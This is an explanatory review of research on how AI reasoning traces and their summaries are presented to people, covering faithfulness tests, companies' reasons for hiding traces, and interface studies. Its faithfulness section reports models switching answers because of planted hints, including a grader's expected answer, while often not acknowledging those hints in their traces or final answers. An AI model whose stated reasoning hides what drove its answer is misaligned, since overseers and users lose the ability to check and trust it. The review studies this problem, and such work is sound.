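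The experiments don't support treating every human-like cue as dangerous, but they give little reason to add one to reasoning text that people are supposed to check. Praise and emojis contain nothing to check, so removing them loses little. Hedges, however, can help people when they reflect how likely the answer is to be wrong.

"Wait" is a harder case because it can mark the point where a model abandoned one approach for another, which might prompt a reader to look more closely. Deleting only the word could make the trace more confusing, and deleting the abandoned approach as well would hide the change of direction.

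Designers can remove human-like cues from the text users see without changing the answer, but training a model to write its reasoning differently may affect how well it solves problems. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek's early R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces, and its accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write more readable ones. They conclude that developers should let models write whatever intermediate text works best and ask people to trust an answer only after someone has verified it.

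A direct test would show people the same trace with and without its "hmm", "wait" and "I think", and compare how often they accept right and wrong answers. Reliably detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 75% to 80% would take about 1,100 judgments of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person judged several.

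## What does a summary of the reasoning leave out?

A summary can leave out the assumptions, doubts and abandoned attempts that would help a reader check an answer, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Researchers have studied much more closely what the reasoning text itself leaves out about the model's computation. That text can omit something that changed the answer, and a summary based on it will omit the same thing.

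### What the trace leaves out

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Researchers can't easily tell what that was from the model's computation, so they often add a hint to the prompt. They ask a question with and without the hint, and if the answer changes to match it, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test how often two models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

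Young then tested R1 and 11 other open-weight models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with hints towards a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the option that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint.

Overall, 70% of the traces did. The rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The DeepSeek model scored higher than the older R1 (75%), and Qwen3.5-27B (68%) scored higher than the older QwQ-32B (56%). This is weak evidence that traces are becoming more faithful. Young tested only open-weight models, so the results don't cover the latest versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini.

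The next table also gives results from a second method, which counted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three AI judges.

| What the hint said | Cases | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
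| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

The professor's opinion shows why the method matters. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 classified only about half as showing that the answer depended on the opinion. Someone reading the others would know about the professor but might think the opinion hadn't influenced the answer. This hint is also one of the closest to ordinary conversation, where users often say what they or an expert think.

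Young's figure for R1 is almost twice Chen's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the criterion was broader, and the model may have changed. Neither figure is therefore a good estimate of how often traces are faithful in everyday use.

Some of the unacknowledged cases may also be harmless, because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list, with no written hint, produced a matching change in about 3% of runs. If chance caused changes at that rate, it would account for more than a quarter of the cases in the table's first row. Excluding those cases would raise the row's acknowledgment rate from 36% to about 50%.

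Models that wrote longer traces weren't more faithful. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think had 3,818 tokens, about four times the median of 951 for gpt-oss-120b. Yet OLMo acknowledged 57% of the hints and gpt-oss 85%. Within the two models that Chen's team tested, the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones.

A keyword search found the hints in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short answer naming that option would leave out almost everything in the trace. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

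An unfaithful trace can still be useful if it contains a sound argument, because a reader can check the argument without knowing how the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to a reader who can't check the argument and has to judge whether the model had a good reason for its answer.

### Why companies show summaries

OpenAI explained its decision to hide reasoning traces when it launched o1, its first reasoning model. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI as considering user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI hoped to check the reasoning for attempts to manipulate the user, for example. It argued that monitoring would work only if it didn't train the model to keep its reasoning acceptable, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered reasoning.

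Willison, a software developer, took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing other companies from training models on OpenAI's reasoning traces. He called the decision to hide the traces "a big step backwards" for developers who need to see how a model handled their prompt. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it gave two more reasons not to show users the raw text: the text may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model.

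Anthropic introduced summaries more gradually. According to *Claude 4*, its May 2025 launch announcement, a smaller model condensed long traces, but only about 5% of traces needed this and users saw the rest in full. Developers who wanted every raw trace could ask the sales team for access. The company said the change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", Axios reported in *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Anthropic's current guide says that summaries prevent misuse and that some models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Anthropic also says that a summary preserves the key ideas, but the ideas that matter most to the model's solution may not be the ones a reader most needs to check.

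Google's explanation was more about readers. In 2025 it replaced the raw traces in AI Studio, its website for developers, with summaries. Developers complained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on its forum. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, replied that very few people read the raw text in the Gemini app. He thought summaries made a better product there, but accepted that developers had good reasons to want the full text.

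In another reply in *Massive Regression*, Google conceded that the summaries weren't detailed enough for debugging prompts or "validating Gemini's assumptions". This is probably the companies' most useful statement for judging what summaries lose, because it is specific. Security and competition may be legitimate reasons to hide a trace, but they aren't evidence that a summary tells readers what they need to know.

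### What gets lost between the trace and the summary

If a summary contains only what was in the trace, the chance that its reader learns about an influence on the answer is

$$P(\text{in summary}) = P(\text{in trace}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{in trace})$$

If 70% of traces mention the influence, as in Young's experiment, and summaries keep half of those mentions, the reader would learn about it 35% of the time. The one-half figure is only an illustration, since Young didn't test summaries.

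An everyday question shows what else could disappear. Suppose someone asks how much paint they need for the walls of a room measuring 4 by 5 metres. Here are an invented trace and summary:

- Trace: "Probably about 10 litres. The perimeter is 18 m. They don't give the height, so say 2.5 m, which makes 45 m². Subtract the door and windows? I don't know their size, so no. Two coats makes 90 m². A litre covers 10 m², I think, or maybe 12. That's 9 litres, so 10 is fine."
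- Summary: "I calculated a wall area of 45 m², allowed for two coats at 10 m² per litre and rounded up to 10 litres."

The summary is accurate and much easier to read, but it leaves out that the model made up the height. If the walls are 3 metres high, the job needs 10.8 litres and the paint will run out. Unsupported assumptions like this are probably the most important things for a summary to keep, because the user may know the right figure when the model doesn't.

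The doubt about coverage is also useful because it gives the user a reason to check the tin. Abandoned approaches seem less important when the model dropped them because they failed. Here, though, the model dropped the plan to subtract the door and windows because it lacked information the user could have supplied.

The trace also gives the answer before the calculation. The calculation might be a real check, or the model might have chosen figures to justify its first guess. The summary includes only the calculation, so the reader has no reason to suspect that the answer came first.

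*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of summaries with hidden traces. It found that the answer came before the derivation in 9 of 18 Claude Opus 4.8 traces on competition maths problems, and that one summary kept only some closing remarks about formatting. This shows that a summary can lose the whole argument, but the sample is too small to show how often that happens.

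A summary that leaves out the model's doubts could also make an answer more persuasive, as the results for hesitant sentences in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggest. As with other hedges, omitting them matters most if the model hesitates more when it is wrong.

Open-weight models make a larger study practical, because researchers can read the whole trace. They could mark every assumption, doubt and abandoned approach, have another model summarise the text, and count how many remain in the summary. The results might not apply to commercial products, whose summarising models may have different instructions. Palod and colleagues generated summaries of R1's traces but measured how people judged the answers, not what the summaries left out.

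### Text for the model and text for the reader

Readers may still prefer a summary that leaves out something important. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of text about questions on overlapping dates. One question listed a man's jobs and asked where else he worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer was the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

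The researchers used four kinds of text: R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the traces, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and short texts generated by fixed rules, which named the type of overlap and the relevant fact. They call the explanations post-hoc, although GPT-4o-mini had access to R1's trace when it wrote them. Each kind had its own group of 25 people, who rated five examples from 1 to 5.

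| Average rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-based text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
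| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 3.46 look like averages.)

People found the traces much harder work than anything else. They also rated the summaries much better than the traces for having no missing steps, even though GPT-4o-mini made the summaries by shortening the traces. The people who read summaries never saw the traces, so they could only judge whether the text seemed complete. A high rating for completeness is therefore poor evidence that a summary has kept what matters. The same problem affects ratings of what the researchers call faithfulness, by which they mean how well the text seemed to hold together and fit the facts, not whether it reflected the model's computation.

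The summaries also weren't designed for checking answers. According to a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the prompt for GPT-4o-mini specified "key events and outcomes" in under 100 words and included no instruction to keep doubts or assumptions. Participants only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether any of the texts would have helped them catch a wrong answer.

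The researchers then trained four small language models on each kind of text, paired with correct answers. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, even though readers liked them least. The rule-based texts, which people generally rated highest, produced some of the least accurate models. The texts differed in length, style and content, so it is hard to say why some produced more accurate models than others.

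Reasoning text can help a model even when its steps are false. In another test, Bhambri and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong reasoning followed by the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B then got 64% of the date questions right, compared with 53% after training on correct reasoning and 60% after training on answers alone. The larger Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with correct reasoning (82%) than with wrong reasoning (79%). Correct steps therefore don't seem essential, though wrong steps aren't reliably better.

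One model trained this way wrote that it needed to use the man's job at a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered that he had worked at the museum. An accurate summary of that trace would give the reader a false reason for the correct answer. The case is extreme because researchers trained the model to do this, but it shows that even a perfect summary can be no more reliable than the trace it summarizes.

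Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for users instead of expecting one text to serve both the model and the reader. But an explanation written for readers can reflect what produced the answer less accurately, and readers' ratings wouldn't reveal this.

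## Which ways of presenting reasoning help people check it?

Splitting short solutions into clear steps has helped people find mistakes in them, and making people think before they see the AI's help has led them to accept fewer wrong answers. But people sometimes dislike the display that helps them most, and thinking first may also make them reject more right answers. Software can make long reasoning traces easier to navigate, but no published experiment appears to show that it helps people catch mistakes in them.

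### One solution in four formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of displaying the same solution to a school maths problem. In one problem, a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile is 6 inches across, and the reader needs the area in square feet. The width is 60 inches (5 feet) and the length is 120 inches (10 feet), so the area is 50 square feet. The formats work roughly like this:

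| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Paragraphs that convert each side to feet and multiply |
| Interactive text | The same steps one at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back |
| Pseudo-code | Lines such as "width = 10 × 6 / 12", with a panel showing the current value of each variable |
| Graph | Boxes for the tile counts and tile size, with links leading to 5 feet, 10 feet and then 50 square feet |

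The three interactive formats also keep the question and a list of its key numbers beside the solution. Each quantity has its own colour wherever it appears, so a reader can trace the 10 feet back to the 20 tiles.

The researchers analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one format to judge ten solutions of four to seven steps. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Students who thought a solution was wrong had to name the faulty step.

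| Format | Judged correctly | Named the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't establish that the graph is best. The time savings of five to seven seconds weren't significant either. (The paper gives an identical overall test statistic for all three measures, probably by mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are a safer guide.)

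The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. An interactive format could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious, and one correct solution per student is too few to measure false alarms well. The second column is more convincing because suspicion alone doesn't tell a student which step is wrong.

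It is also unclear which feature helped. Interactive text had no graph or code but still did better than plain text, and pseudo-code did about as well without hiding the later steps. The side panel and the colours remain plausible causes because all three interactive formats had them. They make it easier to compare a step with the question, which should encourage checking if people weigh the effort against the benefit.

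### When more structure gets in the way

Lim and colleagues found that plain steps could work better than more elaborate structures. They gave 50 people GPT-5's solutions to maths, factual and logic problems. The solutions came in six formats, and some contained one planted error.

| Format | Noticed an error | Located it | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
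| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The "located" column covers only people who pointed to a particular step. They chose the right one 95.5% of the time with plain steps and 57.1% with a plan. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 15 to 61 percentage points, so its size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between readers.

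This result could still be due to the particular errors. The researchers planted errors in the same six problems for both formats, and about four people saw each faulty solution. Two or three confusing examples could therefore account for most of the nine times that people given a plan picked the wrong step. A plan can also mention a calculation before the solution carries it out, which may make it harder to decide which step is wrong.

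The false-alarm rates are even less certain. Only two of 26 people (7.7%) wrongly reported an error in a correct solution shown as plain steps, compared with five of 24 (20.8%) when it was shown as subproblems. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +32 percentage points.

People noticed that something was wrong at least 92% of the time in every format. This may be because each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. If two versions disagreed, at least one had to be wrong, a clue that users don't normally get.

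Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that didn't help them most. The plan received the most votes overall, but only two more than plain steps. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps and 6 chose the plan. People therefore judged the formats better when asked this specific question than they did in the overall vote.

The solutions averaged only 3.79 steps, so the study doesn't test long traces, and neither does the one by Zhou and colleagues. A plan adds little to such a short argument, but it might be much more useful in a trace with a hundred steps, where the reader first has to find the relevant part.

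The two studies seem to disagree about structure, but Lim's baseline solutions were already divided into numbered steps, while Zhou's were in paragraphs. Lim also used a different prompt for each format, so the model wrote a different solution each time, while Zhou's formats all displayed the same solution. Both sets of results are compatible with the idea that separate steps help but extra layers on top of them may not.

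### The same argument as text and as a graph

Whether a graph helps also depends on the problem. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared graphs with text that had headings and bullet points, and generated both from the same argument. This is a fairer test of the graph than comparing it with plain paragraphs.

Their graphs link claims to the conclusions they support or oppose. In a puzzle about when someone could have visited a park, one box contains "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". Readers can hover over a box to see the full sentence and open or close branches of the argument.

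The 204 participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual ones, in which they completed a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 problems, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning as text or a graph, and could then change their answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the problems.

| Effect of a graph compared with text (percentage points) | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
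|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14 | no significant difference |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | no significant difference | +19 |
| Overruled a wrong AI and answered correctly | +13 | −23 |
| Satisfaction | lower | higher |

On verbal puzzles, the benefit came from the hard ones, where people with graphs followed the AI's wrong answers 20 points less often. The evidence for an overall benefit is weaker. Across right and wrong AI answers, people with graphs made the appropriate choice on these puzzles about 6 points more often, which wasn't quite significant (p = 0.064).

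The contrast between the two kinds of puzzle is stronger evidence than either result alone. The researchers argue that the results differ because a graph can directly show the links between claims that make up a logical argument, while a visual pattern has to be checked against the picture. A graph that describes shapes in words gives the reader more to keep in mind. Several participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself.

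People were less satisfied with the graphs in the verbal puzzles, where the graphs helped, perhaps partly because they noticed more of the AI's mistakes. About 23% of those who used graphs for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". A company that chose between displays by customer satisfaction could pick the less useful one for both kinds of puzzle.

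### Finding a way through a long trace

Readers of a long trace have to decide where to look before they can check anything. One solution is to show a summary first and let readers open the full trace beneath it. They can then still find what the summary leaves out, but only if they look for it.

ReTrace, a system by Felder and colleagues, splits a DeepSeek R1 trace into numbered lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts the lines into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer) and summarises each phase. Readers see the phases either as four large blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original lines.

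The researchers tested ReTrace with 18 people, who each used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text on different problems.

| Median result, unless stated | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
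| People who correctly judged the final answer | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

People found the visual displays easier, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the raw text. But the displays didn't improve their judgments of the answer or significantly change how long they took. The problems were too easy to show much improvement. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the reader needs the total. Most people can work out that it is 72 without reading any reasoning.

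The large improvement in estimating the amount of checking is also less impressive than it looks, because both displays showed that figure. The figure is still useful to readers. Checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in the clips trace and 88% in one about a medieval war, so someone who wants to verify the argument could start with the much shorter first solution. The later checks would matter mainly if the model changed its answer.

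ReTrace only organises a trace, while ReasonDiag, the system described in *When the Chain Breaks*, also looks for mistakes. It splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and works out which earlier claims each one depends on. It checks facts by searching the web, and checks logic by translating claims into formulas that a separate program can test. Readers see suspected errors in red, with arcs to the later steps they may have affected.

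In one case study, a participant examined a DeepSeek R1 trace about a baseball player's 1977 statistics. The model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps. The participant followed the links back from the answer and found that no step in between had confirmed the figure.

The automatic checks are unreliable. The researchers labelled the errors in 13 traces, with 28 to 154 checkable sentences each. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, if a trace had 100 checkable sentences and ten were wrong, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences and catch eight of the errors. A reader who checked only those 26 sentences, instead of all 100, would miss the other two errors. If GPT-5 were simply asked to judge each sentence, it would flag about 15 and catch six or seven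 errors.

The researchers chose to accept more false alarms because missed errors are harder for readers to recover from. That is reasonable if readers check the flags, but they may start to ignore them if they keep finding false alarms. The share of flags that were correct ranged from 5% to 79% across the 13 traces. Almost half of the false alarms came from the system misjudging an early step and then flagging later steps that depended on it, so readers can sometimes dismiss many at once.

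Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers conclude that it helps people find errors better than plain text does, but they didn't measure how accurately people found errors with either. Given the results for graphs, the high ratings aren't good evidence that the tool improved people's judgment.

### Making people think before they see the AI's help

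Designers can also delay the explanation without changing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate, but identified the right ingredient to replace only 75% of the time.

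The researchers tried three ways of making people think first:

- people chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds;
- people saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button;
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

They compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The table combines the results for each type, because the designs within each type didn't differ significantly.

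| | No AI | Help shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| The same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Thinking first reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people who did so still did much worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong. Thinking first also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the 19-point improvement in those cases should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points if thinking first had not changed how well people did when the AI was right.

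Performance on the AI's right answers therefore probably fell. Let $x$ be the share of meals on which people chose the right ingredient when the AI was right. For people who saw the help immediately,

$$0.75x + 0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.56$$

which gives an $x$ of 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for people who had to think first. This is only a rough estimate, and a 5-point difference could be due to chance. But if both effects are real and stay the same size, thinking first would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. Two-sided explanations involve a similar trade-off.

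The designs take different amounts of time. The 30-second wait adds six and a half minutes over the 13 meals that people judged with each design, which is a lot in a study that took 15 minutes on average. Giving a tentative answer takes only as long as forming one, which some people would do anyway. Pressing a button takes almost no time, but a similar button had no clear effect on acceptance in the factual experiment by Sun and colleagues.

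Making people think first reduced their satisfaction less than Buçinca and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Only the difference in perceived complexity was significant. People trusted the AI slightly less when they had to think first (3.72 compared with 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but chance could explain both differences.

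The researchers also warn that thinking first mostly benefits people who enjoy mental effort, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement. On the simpler task of choosing the ingredient, the benefit was fairly widely shared, with those people improving by 21 points and everyone else by 17.

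It's uncertain whether any of this applies to reasoning traces. The explanations in the meal experiment were a few numbers, and someone who has already chosen an ingredient can compare their choice with the AI's at a glance. Comparing an answer with thousands of words of reasoning takes much more work.

In the 559-person trial by Fernandes and colleagues, delaying the answer didn't seem to help the group shown the full reasoning trace. This is weak evidence against asking people for a tentative answer, because participants in that group used a different model and could read the AI's reasoning without first committing to their own answer.

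### Explaining the difference from the user's own view

An explanation could directly address the answer a person already has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that ordinary explanations justify the AI's choice without addressing what the user already thinks. Their contrastive explanations describe how the AI's choice differs from a prediction of what the person would choose.

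In the bathroom problem, for example, an ordinary explanation would convert the sides to 5 and 10 feet and multiply them. A contrastive one might read: "You may have got 200 by multiplying 10 by 20. That is the number of tiles, and each tile covers only a quarter of a square foot." Both lead to 50 square feet, but only the contrastive one shows the reader what they probably did wrong.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. This skill differs from catching the AI's mistakes, but people who get better at a task should also get better at checking an AI that does it.

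The approach relies on guessing the user's view correctly. Someone who had made a different mistake, such as forgetting to convert inches to feet, would learn little from a correction about counting tiles. Asking users for a tentative answer first would remove the guesswork but take extra effort, and the AI could still be wrong. Unlike a two-sided explanation, a contrastive one argues for the AI's answer, so when that answer is wrong, the explanation could persuade someone to give up a right answer by describing it as a common mistake.
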